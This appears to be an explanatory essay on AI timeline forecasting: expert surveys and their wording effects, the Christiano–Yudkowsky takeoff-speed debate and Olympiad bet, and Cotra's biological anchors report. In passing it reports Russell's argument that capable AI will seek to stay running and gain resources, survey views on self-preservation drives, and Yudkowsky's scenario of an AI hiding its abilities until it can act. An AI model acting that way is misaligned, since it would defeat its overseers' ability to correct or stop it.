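Armstrong also labelled each predictor as an expert or a non-expert. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) placed AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The spread of waiting times was almost the same in both groups, and much the same in 15 predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that there was no sign that expertise improved the predictions. They also tested the idea that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, and found little support for it. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

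These results are good evidence that people tend to predict AI about twenty years ahead, but weaker evidence that expertise is useless. Two groups can predict similar waiting times and still differ in accuracy, as Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged. The experts were also a narrow set, since by Muehlhauser's count most of the predictions came from a few overlapping circles. In 2017, Toby Walsh asked experts and non-experts the same question, and their answers differed by more than two decades. The median answer was 2061 among AI experts, 2065 among roboticists and 2039 among non-experts. The non-experts were readers of an online article about a poker-playing program, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), so they may have been unusually impressed by AI.

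Armstrong and Sotala compared published predictions with surveys and found that surveys gave later dates. AI Impacts objected that the published predictions came largely from recent decades while all the survey data came from 1973, so the gap might only reflect a difference between periods. When it roughly compared similar groups, surveys still gave later dates, typically by about a decade and at most by two. People with surprising views are probably more likely to publish them, while surveys also reach people who would not otherwise have offered a date.

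### How Grace and colleagues chose their respondents

| Survey | Whom the team contacted | Replies | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | All authors at two leading machine learning conferences | 352 of 1,634 (21%) | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | A random half of the authors at the same two conferences | About 700 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
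| 2023 | Authors at five conferences and one journal | 2,778 of 18,459 (15%) | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

Most of the people contacted did not reply, which would bias the results if people with strong views about AI were more likely to answer. The team tried to prevent this by keeping the invitations vague about the subject. In 2023 it also offered $50, after a trial in which offering payment substantially increased the number of replies.

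*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* compared the 2016 respondents with a random sample of people who had not responded to the invitation. The respondents had fewer citations on average (about 2,700 against 4,500) and fewer years in the field (8.6 against 11.1). Neither characteristic predicted a person's date for HLMI, so these differences probably did little to bias the forecasts. The two groups may still have differed in opinions that nobody measured.

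Forecasts varied far more with where respondents had studied. In 2016, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those with degrees from North America expected it in 74. Grace and colleagues found that by 2023 the Asian group expected HLMI only 11 years earlier than everyone else. Nobody has explained the gap, but differences in knowledge of machine learning seem an unlikely cause, since both groups published at the same conferences.

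In 2019, another team resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that their 50% date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was small and the change was not statistically significant. The wider 2019 survey is hard to compare with the others in the series because its designers reworded many questions and changed the definition of HLMI, as *2022 expert survey on progress in ai* notes.

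### How the wording changes the date

Each survey asked about timing in two ways. Half of the respondents named the years by which they thought a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived (fixed probabilities). The other half gave the chance that it would arrive within set periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years (fixed years). A person with a settled timeline would give answers that fit the same probability curve either way.

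The two versions of the question produced different answers. In 2016, the median respondent asked to name a year put a 50% chance of HLMI 40 years away, while the median respondent asked for the chance within 40 years said 30%. In 2023, the 50% point was 17 years away when the question fixed the probability and 34 years away when it fixed the year. The well-known date of 2047 comes from giving both versions equal weight. Using only fixed probabilities, as Müller and Bostrom did, would have given 2040, and using only fixed years would have given 2057. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate.

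Asking about occupations instead of tasks made a larger difference. These are the median answers from 2016, as given in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016):

| Question | Machines can do every task (HLMI) | Machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 15 | 50 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 40 | 90 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 100 | 200 |
| Chance within 10 years | 1% | 0% |
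| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 0.01% |

At twenty years, the two estimates differ by a factor of a thousand. The gap between the combined 50% dates was more than sixty years in all three surveys, so it wasn't peculiar to one sample. Grace and colleagues suggest two possible causes besides confusion between feasibility and adoption. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Also, before answering the question about occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated.

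Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded respondents of difficulties that "every task" did not bring to mind. Their forecasts for their own job support this explanation. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of automating AI researchers' work within 50 years, ten years later than for machines that could do every task, presumably including that work. Scott Alexander suggested on Slate Star Codex that researchers picture their own work in detail and other people's only vaguely. In 2023, respondents most often named computer and mathematical jobs as likely to be among the last automated.

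A respondent who had worked out a forecast beforehand should not be so sensitive to the form of the question. Most respondents seem to have produced their estimates on the spot, as Karnofsky suspected of the surveys available in 2016. Averaging thousands of these estimates removes some random error but none of the error that the wording introduces. The wording stayed almost the same between surveys, so changes in the forecast dates are more informative than the dates themselves.

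### What respondents thought of the intelligence explosion and of Russell's argument

In 2016 the team gave some respondents a short version of Good's argument and asked how likely it was to be broadly correct. The argument was that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and that within five years this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster.

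| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 81–100% | 12% |
| 61–80% | 17% |
| 41–60% | 21% |
| 21–40% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 26% |

The field was divided, with more doubters than believers. This is quite different from the "overall skepticism" that the AAAI panel reported in 2009, though the panel did not count opinions. The same respondents were more doubtful about quick results. Their median estimate of the chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession was 10% within two years of HLMI and 50% within thirty. Alexander found it odd that respondents were so much more willing to accept the argument than to predict the event. But the argument is only that the loop "could" have this effect, and within five years rather than two, so a careful respondent could accept it and still give a low probability for two years.

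The team also quoted Stuart Russell on why advanced AI might be dangerous. He argued that the goal people give a machine may not match human values, which are hard to specify. A sufficiently capable machine will try to stay in operation and acquire resources, because both help it achieve whatever goal it has. A system that optimises some quantities will also often push the ones its designers left out to extremes, so it can do exactly what it was asked and still produce a result people don't want.

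In 2016, 70% of respondents thought this argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem, and only 11% said the problem was not real. Yet 63% thought it less valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI. Long timelines could be at most part of the reason respondents accepted the argument but saw no urgency. By 2023, the expected date of HLMI had come much closer, and the share who called the problem very important or among the most important in the field had risen from 39% to 54%. Respondents still did not generally think it more valuable to work on than other problems.

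### What moved the answers between 2022 and 2023

From 2016 to 2022 the 50% date moved by one year, from 2061 to 2060. *Superintelligence* was already a bestseller, and GPT-3 and much more writing about AI risk appeared during those years. In the fourteen months between the 2022 survey and the next one, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, other companies released rivals, and researchers and executives signed two widely publicised letters about the dangers of AI.

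A change in the sample probably did not cause the shift. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, but respondents from the original two conferences had very similar opinions to the rest. The wording doesn't explain the shift either, since even the 2023 version that produced the later forecast gave 34 years, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

The letters are a more plausible cause, because they showed researchers that respected colleagues took advanced AI seriously. But the letters were about danger, so if they had changed many minds, answers about danger would probably have changed too, and those barely moved. The median chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similar disaster stayed at 5%, and the average chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI fell from 14% to 9%. The medians for an intelligence explosion also stayed almost exactly where they had been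 in 2016, even though respondents' timelines had changed.

The new systems are therefore the most likely cause, though how they had this effect is puzzling. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller, the 50% dates moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 of them moved later. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so a forecaster who based its date on particular abilities would not move it thirteen years because of such small changes. Most respondents apparently updated a general impression of how fast AI was advancing. The date by which they gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving moved only from 2029 to 2027.

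Grace and colleagues did not ask people why they had changed their minds, and they mostly surveyed different people each time. Their data do not show whether a respondent had used ChatGPT or had only heard colleagues talk about it.

### What researchers know of the arguments and of each other

In 2016, 39% of respondents said they had thought a lot or a great deal about when HLMI would arrive, and 33% said little or very little. The surveys did not ask which arguments they had read. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) came closer by asking 111 people how well they knew particular ideas from AI safety. Most worked in academic machine learning, and about 9% were safety researchers, many of them from a fellowship in which Field took part. About 10% of the people contacted replied.

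One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, the claim that machines with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation. It is the second step of Russell's argument. Only 21% of respondents knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. But 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, so many had evidently met the idea under another name or thought of it themselves.

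Field suggests that much scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with this research. People who knew of instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. Some of the correlation may also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to learn the terms.

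An experiment within the survey tested this more directly. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings: Russell's argument, a warning by Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that did not mention AGI. Before and after reading, respondents rated the same nine statements, several of which were based on objections from interviews by Vael Gates. Concern rose slightly, but too little to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached that part of the survey, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The result still counts against the idea that most sceptics would change their minds if they were simply shown the argument.

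Researchers may also be mistaken about what their colleagues think. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language, in May and June 2022. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements and estimated what share of their colleagues would agree. The results come from 327 active researchers, about 5% of those who qualified.

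| Statement (shortened) | Respondents' average guess | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important NLP problem | 47% | 17% |
| A language model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 49% | 51% |
| Tests that use only text can measure language understanding | 47% | 36% |

Respondents' guess about scaling was the least accurate in the survey. They knew that the field was divided on AGI. About 58% agreed that AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and 57% that recent large models were significant steps towards it, both close to what respondents had guessed. The few who felt completely sure of their guesses had the largest average error.

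Michael and colleagues suspect that public discussion had made faith in scaling look more common than it was. The sample was probably skewed towards Twitter users, since 37% of respondents had heard about the survey there, so people outside that discussion may have guessed differently. This overestimate matters for anyone who bases a timeline on what the field seems to believe. In mid-2022, a newcomer who adopted the view of scaling attributed to "most researchers" would have adopted one that only about one in six held.

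Grace's team found that respondents also underestimated their disagreement about dates. In 2016, more than half thought they did "not much" disagree with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive, although individual forecasts varied enormously. By 2023, that share had fallen to 44%.

### Surveys since 2025, and answers that events have overtaken

In March 2025 an AAAI panel on the future of AI research published a survey of 475 people. About 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. In Field's survey, 27% agreed that existing machine learning paradigms could produce it. Neither question was about when AGI would arrive, though journalists sometimes treat such answers as long timelines. Shane Legg expects AGI to need some new algorithms but still gives it an even chance of arriving by 2028.

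Large surveys have not kept up with the technology. In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still used the 2023 survey as the most recent large one, and its final version had appeared in a journal only in October 2025, two years after researchers filled in the questionnaire. To address this, the Forecasting Research Institute set up its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2025, which questions the same experts repeatedly and so can show whether individuals change their minds, as Grace's separate samples cannot. The institute's median forecast for AGI in spring 2026 was 2050, slightly later than the 2023 survey's 2047 even though the institute's definition leaves out physical work, so expert forecasts as a whole have not simply kept moving earlier since ChatGPT.

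In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) checked the survey's forecasts for specific tasks. By Levermore's count, respondents had expected nine of the tasks to be feasible by then, and ten were. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, was 0.21, where zero is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Multiplying or dividing all their predicted waiting times by 1.5 would have worsened the score.

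That result is good for the overall pace but less impressive for individual tasks. If Levermore scored all 32 tasks, a forecaster who gave each one a 31% chance would also have received a score of about 0.21. Levermore also warned that accuracy over a few years may not carry over to longer forecasts.

At least one of the long forecasts for mathematics now seems much too late. In 2016 respondents expected machines to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for undergraduates, in about 34 years. Nine years later, in July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, though that contest is for school pupils and Putnam problems draw on university mathematics. The 2016 respondents also expected machines to take about 43 years to prove publishable theorems routinely. In 2023 respondents cut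 that to 22 years, and gave 27 years, or 2050, for solving a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems.

In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, to illustrate a limit on forecasting. They argued that people can estimate how long steady work will take, but that nobody knew how to predict when this problem would be solved, because the solution depended on an insight that no one had reached. For that reason, the 2023 respondents' estimate of 27 years for such problems deserves little weight.

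The 2047 date for HLMI could still be right despite fast progress in mathematics, because HLMI also requires machines to do every physical job. In 2023, respondents expected machines to be able to wire a new house by about 2040, and apparently none can yet.

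## Christiano's case for gradual takeoff, 2018

In the 2016 survey, machine learning researchers were divided over whether AI would cause an intelligence explosion. Many people in the AI safety community expected an abrupt one. In February 2018 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, argued against this view in his essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He agreed that AI would eventually make growth explosively fast, but thought weaker systems would first transform the world economy over several years. Robin Hanson had defended gradual progress ten years earlier, but Christiano's argument did not rely on Hanson's claims about brain emulation or about AI being a collection of many small parts.

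### A test based on world output

Christiano proposed a test that anyone could check against economic statistics. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. If output doubles in n years, it grows by 2^(1/n) − 1 a year:

| World output doubles in | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 25 years (roughly the recent pace) | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9% |
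| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

The word "complete" means that the four-year doubling has to end before the one-year doubling begins. If the two periods could overlap, the test would be trivial, because any year in which output doubles falls inside a four-year period in which it at least doubles. Christiano also expected an eight-year doubling to end before a two-year doubling began, and so on, so the test in effect limits how sharply growth can accelerate. Smoothly accelerating growth fails the test only if each doubling takes less than a quarter as long as the one before. If doublings took 24 years, then 12, 6, 3 and so on, takeoff would count as slow, although output would in theory become infinite after 48 years.

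"Slow" is therefore a confusing name. Mainstream projections put world economic growth near 3% a year for decades to come, and even China's economy grew by only about 14% in 2007, its fastest year this century. Christiano was predicting 19% for the whole world. *Heretical thoughts on AI* quotes a passage of the essay in which he expected AI to bring annual growth of perhaps 50% years before it brought 100%. This is a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's definitions, since a slow one takes decades. A later forum post, *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, proposed replacements such as "smooth" and "sharp", but the old names stayed in use.

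Christiano also argued that a slow takeoff means AI changes the world sooner, because weaker systems will already have had large effects by the time superintelligence arrives. Yudkowsky thought this misleading because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence to arrive later. The large effects would then be earlier relative to superintelligence, but not necessarily relative to today.

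How people should prepare depends on the speed of takeoff. In a slow takeoff, researchers can test safety methods on weaker systems first, but Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) points out that many companies and countries will shape the outcome, and nobody will control it. In a fast takeoff, the safety methods have to be ready beforehand, and a single project may decide the outcome.

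### Why a weaker version should come first

Christiano's basic argument has two premises. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, and a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would still have an enormous effect. If both are true, AI will have an enormous effect before anyone builds the world-changing version.

Competition makes the first premise more than a truism. Christiano argued that if a company can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could have raised half as much to train a less powerful one that would still transform the economy, and earned extraordinary profits in the meantime. As long as many developers are looking for such opportunities, somebody will usually take the earlier one.

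This also explains why he was not much troubled by AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players in 2016 and 2017. Few people had spent much on Go programs before DeepMind put a large team on the problem, so a sudden large improvement was possible. He expected far more money to go into AI by the time it became transformative, leaving fewer neglected problems where this could happen.

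Yudkowsky attacked the second premise, arguing that a precursor with 95% of the technology often has much less than 10% of the impact. No cryptocurrency released a year before Bitcoin used most of the same ideas and carried a tenth of the transactions. Christiano considered nuclear weapons the biggest exception to his rule, but thought the historical record mostly supported his view.

### Four reasons to expect a jump

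Christiano considered the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, which Yudkowsky had used since 2008, the best argument for fast takeoff. If the last AI before AGI were like a chimpanzee, it would have little economic value, and the next step would transform the world. Alexander adds that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, with no dramatic result, and roughly quadrupled again between chimpanzees and humans, who went on to build spaceships.

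Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or pass on knowledge. Simple changes might have improved those abilities greatly, but natural selection was unlikely to favor them until they helped survival. Developers will be trying to make AI useful from the start, so they should find such changes early. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs excellent products but forgets to set up a sales department. Its sales jump when it adds one, but a company that cared about profit would have done so earlier.

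*Continuing the takeoffs debate* identifies two assumptions behind this reply. The first is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. If not, human ancestors crossed a real threshold, and there may be one for AI too. The second is that developers will keep finding every simple, powerful change to their systems. Developers of language models have not quite done this. Asking a model to reason step by step greatly improves its answers to many problems, but the technique became widely known only in 2022, more than a year after GPT-3 came out. Such a delay is tiny on an evolutionary timescale, but it could matter a good deal during a takeoff.

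Fast takeoff might instead come from someone discovering a single missing ingredient of intelligence. Christiano thought this would be historically unusual, and that past AI applications had depended relatively little on key insights. Yudkowsky's counterexamples included the Wright brothers' aeroplane, the fission bomb and the transformer. One reader of the essay suggested looking at algorithms, where a new method can suddenly and greatly reduce the computation needed to solve a whole class of problems. Christiano asked for a case with significant economic impact and said even one would make him more sympathetic to fast takeoff. The reader could offer only a niche result from unpublished research.

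An AI might also cross a threshold, such as the ability to keep learning without limit, and improve abruptly afterwards. Christiano expected developers to accept slower or more expensive systems to cross such a valuable threshold early, so the first system across would still be weak. Yudkowsky found this plausible but insufficient, because the weak system might become very capable as soon as somebody gave it a hundred times more computing power, and Christiano had not shown that this would take years.

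Christiano gave a similar answer on self-improvement, arguing that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. He imagined AI doubling the speed of the whole field's research, then doubling it again six months later, and again three months after that, which would be explosive growth without a sudden jump. Yudkowsky answered with his nuclear reactor analogy, in which multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 lead to completely different results. He thought the mediocre stage might last a month, or an hour.

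Alexander found Christiano more convincing here, because AI can take over research gradually, much as interns often do much of a laboratory's work while relying on a professor for the hardest problems. The last few years support this view, since AI systems have helped with AI research for much longer than a month without taking it over. Yudkowsky could reply that they have not yet reached the stage he meant.

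Christiano gave fast takeoff, as defined by his own test, about a one in three chance, and gave the more extreme version that Yudkowsky expected perhaps a 10% to 20% chance.

### How often technology jumps

Christiano appealed to the history of technology without measuring it. In 2020, Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts published a study of 37 technological trends. They extended the past trend in some measure of a technology, such as the size of ships, and calculated how many years of progress at the old rate each new advance equaled.

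They also found five moderate leaps. They counted an event as "robust" only if the result did not depend heavily on how they calculated it. The ten leaps of more than a century include the first atomic bombs and the *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858 that was far bigger than any before it.

These sizes depend on how fast the measure was already rising as well as how far it jumped. If a measure has been rising by 1% a year, a sudden tripling equals about 110 years of progress. If it has been doubling every year, as some measures of AI have, even a thousandfold leap equals only about ten years. A count of 100-year leaps could therefore leave out an advance in AI that would feel extremely abrupt to the people living through it.

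AI Impacts (2015) calls the result only a loose upper bound on how common leaps are in similar trends, because the researchers had picked cases likely to show them. *A prior for technological discontinuities* finds apparently big leaps in 12 of a broader sample of 50 technologies. Its rough guess is that a third of those would survive closer study, which gives four in 50, or 8%. It adds that even this is probably too high.

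AI Impacts separately considered whether AGI might be an exception to the general rarity of leaps, and found the arguments for this "uncompelling, but not decisively so". That seems fair, since the study is a reason to start from a low probability of a leap, but a good argument about how AI works could still outweigh it.

A leap on one measure can also have little effect on the world, as with the *Great Eastern*, which was a commercial failure. Steady progress on a measure can also have a large effect, as commenters on the later debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky pointed out. Matthew Barnett showed that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that nobody could have known from this trend which score would make a model useful. Christiano answered that he would happily predict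 gradual progress on jobs, revenue or any other measure that Yudkowsky preferred.

### The 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through the essay almost paragraph by paragraph in an online chat, then discussed it with Christiano. He complained that Christiano treated smooth progress as the default and explained away each exception.

Yudkowsky also rejected world output as a measure. He expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until an AI killed everyone. He thought regulators would delay useful products such as self-driving cars, but a hostile AI would not wait for approval. An AI might also hide its abilities until it was strong enough to act. Some people who expect gradual progress share part of this doubt. A commenter in *Heretical thoughts on AI*, a discussion of the economist Eli Dourado's scepticism about AI's economic effects, recommended expecting a slow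 takeoff "without economic consequences".

Christiano predicted that, in the years before superintelligence, revenue from AI would grow steadily in many industries. He expected investment to reach trillions of dollars before the most dangerous systems existed. Yudkowsky thought the decisive system might instead be a strange prototype from a neglected area of research, much as the Wright brothers' first aeroplane accounted for a tiny share of spending on transport.

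Christiano and Yudkowsky still found it hard to agree on a bet. Christiano expected steady growth, while Yudkowsky expected steady growth until everyone suddenly died. The two forecasts would look the same until then, and Yudkowsky would not be alive to collect if he won. He also avoided narrow predictions, saying that it would not surprise him much if coding assistants stagnated for five years or if programmers everywhere adopted them within two. Christiano objected that without narrower predictions, Yudkowsky could not later claim that events had proved him right.

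Christiano and Yudkowsky also misunderstood each other. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano's 2022 post about their eventual bet, Yudkowsky listed three events he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own: ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, somebody spending $10 trillion to train one AI model, and the world economy doubling in four years. Christiano was willing to bet on rapid economic growth, but he did not expect programmers to earn that much, and he did not expect a $10 trillion training run until after people had faced the main danger from AI.

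Some of Christiano's other predictions from 2021 have been too cautious. He guessed that revenue from Codex, OpenAI's coding model, would start below $10 million a year and double annually, which gives less than $160 million after four years. By late 2025, Anthropic's coding assistant alone was earning at a rate of about $1 billion a year. But weaker assistants had earned substantial sums first, as his argument requires. He also expected the chipmaker Nvidia to do worse than other companies exposed to AI as competitors eroded its profit margins, but it became the most valuable company in the world.

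### What the Olympiad bet showed

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky finally found a disagreement they could test. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in any year from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those contests at 4%, but would not have been surprised by a bronze or silver medal.

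The bet could provide stronger evidence for Yudkowsky than for Christiano. If an AI won gold, someone who had trusted the two men equally should favour Yudkowsky by 0.16/0.08, or two to one. If none did, they should favour Christiano by only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1 to one. But neither man had thought about the question very carefully, and Christiano said it would be reasonable to change one's mind less than this.

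He also wrote down in advance how losing the bet would change his forecasts. His estimated chance of transformative AI by 2040 might rise from 25% to 40%, and of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, because losing would suggest that engineering effort mattered more than smooth improvement from larger models. But he warned that the bet had little to do with whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, since few people had invested in automated theorem proving.

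Yudkowsky won the bet. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points out of 42 in 2025, which was enough for gold. Christiano confirmed the result. In an announcement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, OpenAI described its system as an experimental model that it would not release for months. The delay did not affect the bet, because Yudkowsky had predicted that the capability would exist, not that the public could use it.

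Neither system solved the sixth problem, the hardest under Christiano's rule, so he was right about that part. He had said he would change his views somewhat less if an AI won gold without solving the hardest problems.

The result is good evidence that Christiano underestimated the speed of progress, but it does little to show that progress jumped. A Google DeepMind system had already scored 28 points in 2024, one point short of gold, and a model from the Chinese company RedNote scored all 42 points in 2026. Three scores by different systems are too few to establish a trend, and the contest changes every year. Even so, a rise of seven points a year looks more like the gradual progress Christiano described than a sudden jump in ability.

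### How readers responded

Several readers said the essay had moved them towards gradual takeoff, most often mentioning Christiano's reply about chimpanzees. Some had not noticed how little evolution had selected chimpanzees for general intelligence. Others had assumed that a slow takeoff meant a weak one. These readers named the step in the argument that had changed their minds, which is better evidence of persuasion than general praise.

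Another reader, however, became less confident in gradual takeoff after reading Christiano's arguments. He already knew Christiano's position and had expected stronger arguments for it. Christiano replied that people who know his views should move away from them about half the time when they hear his reasons. Someone who defers to an expert has already allowed for the expert having good arguments, so the actual arguments can easily turn out weaker than expected.

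The 2021 exchange seems to have undone some of the essay's effect. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Christiano's test would favour slow takeoff fell by about four points after the debate, to 69%. Rafael Harth asked readers to rate their views from 1 (strongly agree with Christiano) to 9 (strongly agree with Yudkowsky), and the median moved from 5 to 7. Alexander, who reports both results, concluded that Christiano was ahead but Yudkowsky had gained ground. Harth's respondents may not be typical. The debate contained little new evidence about AI, so the change probably came from the arguments or how the two men presented them.

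Christiano's way of posing the question outlasted these shifts. Forecasters widely adopted his test, and later work tried to model the period he had described. Tom Davidson's takeoff model for Open Philanthropy estimates how long it would take to go from AI that can do 20% of tasks to AI that can do all of them. Davidson guessed that the second system would need about 10,000 times as much effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. He then simulated how quickly investment and AI's own contributions to research would provide that increase, and got a median of about three years.

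### Agreement about what follows human level

Some critics objected that the dispute was smaller than it looked, because both sides already expected AI to improve extremely fast after reaching human level. Christiano made a similar point in 2018, when he said the two sides disagreed mostly about the period before powerful AGI. A gradual takeoff is also not necessarily safer. Alexander quotes a reader, Raemon, who found it potentially more frightening because the world would keep changing while people tried to carry out their plans, and weaker systems might do great harm before anyone built a superintelligence.

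Defenders of fast takeoff have since used this agreement to argue that smooth progress in AI does not count against them, saying they always expected the jump to come when AI could do AI research by itself. This fairly describes the 2008 argument, but it fits the 2021 exchange less well, because there Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo and GPT-3 as evidence that Hanson's gradualism had failed. If surprising leaps before AI can do its own research support his view, their absence should weaken it.

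Christiano's prediction could fail even if AI keeps improving smoothly. If AI makes world output double during 2030, a slow takeoff would require a four-year doubling that was already under way in 2026. There is no sign of one, as output was still growing at about 3% a year in 2026. People who expect such short timelines should expect a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, and he reportedly thought that AGI within ten years would probably mean a fast takeoff.

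## Cotra's biological anchors report of 2020

Paul Christiano's essay was about the speed of takeoff. He and Dario Amodei then advised Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, on a long report about when takeoff would happen. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI and when a developer could afford it. Her median was about 2050, and two years later she moved it to 2040. Later data suggest that one of her inputs was badly wrong, and correcting it brings the date to around 2030.

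### Why a funder wanted a date

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) puts Open Philanthropy's funds at $20 billion and guesses that the organization supplied most of the money in AI safety. A badly wrong forecast of when transformative AI would arrive could therefore have misdirected much of the field's budget.

In his 2016 review for the foundation, Muehlhauser concluded that people knew "very little" about timelines. His 70% interval for the arrival of human-level AI ran from 10 to 120 years away, and he called that estimate unstable. He gave very little weight to extrapolations like Moravec's, and complained that almost no forecasters explained their reasoning in enough detail for a critic to identify which number was wrong.

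Holden Karnofsky, who led the foundation's work on the subject, had once been a critic. In 2012 he published a long post explaining why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded, would not recommend the Singularity Institute (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). He objected mainly to its arguments about the danger of AI and to the organisation itself, so the post is little guide to when he expected transformative AI. By 2016 he said he had changed his mind about the importance of AI risk.

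Karnofsky later said that Cotra's method influenced his thinking about timelines more than anything else that did not depend on trust. Yet his estimate for 2036 had barely changed since 2016. In 2021 it was still "over 10%", according to Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI* (2024). Cotra's report seems to have given him better reasons for a view he already held, at least about the near term.

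### Two questions about computing power

Cotra asked how many FLOP (arithmetic operations) it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and in what year a project could pay for them. Better algorithms reduce the number of FLOP needed, while cheaper chips and bigger budgets increase how many a project can buy. Forecasters combine these effects in a measure called "effective compute".

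The approach assumes that computing power is the main obstacle. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022) defends this assumption by noting that researchers proposed many of the algorithms behind deep learning decades before computers were fast enough to make those algorithms competitive. Karnofsky's summary for general readers, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, gives the main reason for doubt, which is that a developer also has to find a way for the model to practise the important tasks an enormous number of times. This may be prohibitively difficult for tasks like scientific research.

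### The six anchors

Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, so Cotra took six estimates from biology and gave each a probability. The medians below assume training with 2020 methods.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles a person's learning from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network somewhat larger than the brain, with 1 second to 17 minutes of experience per training example | 10³¹ |
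| Genome | The same computing speed, but only as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ |
| Neural network, medium horizon | As for the short horizon, but with 17 minutes to 12 days per example | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Neural network, long horizon | As for the short horizon, but with 12 days to 32 years per example | 10³⁸ |
| Evolution | Training repeats all the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

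**Lifetime.** A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds performs 10²⁴ operations. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, because AI systems were already using far more data than a person takes in over a lifetime and because babies may be born with useful knowledge. She then ruled out amounts of computation that companies had already used and reduced the probability of slightly larger ones, on the grounds that somebody would probably have built a transformative model already if so little computation were enough. This raised the median to 10²⁸ operations.

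**Evolution.** Cotra assumed that the average ancestor had about the computing power of a nematode worm, 10⁴ operations a second, and that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 10⁴¹ operations. Some readers treated this figure as an upper limit, reasoning that engineers should need no more computation than natural selection did. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* objects that the figure covers the animals' nervous systems but not their environment, which could also take a great deal of computation to simulate.

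**Genome.** The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, far less than the number of connections in the brain. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact. She estimated that if they could, training a model to learn new video games as fast as a person does would cost only about $2 million, yet nobody had done it.

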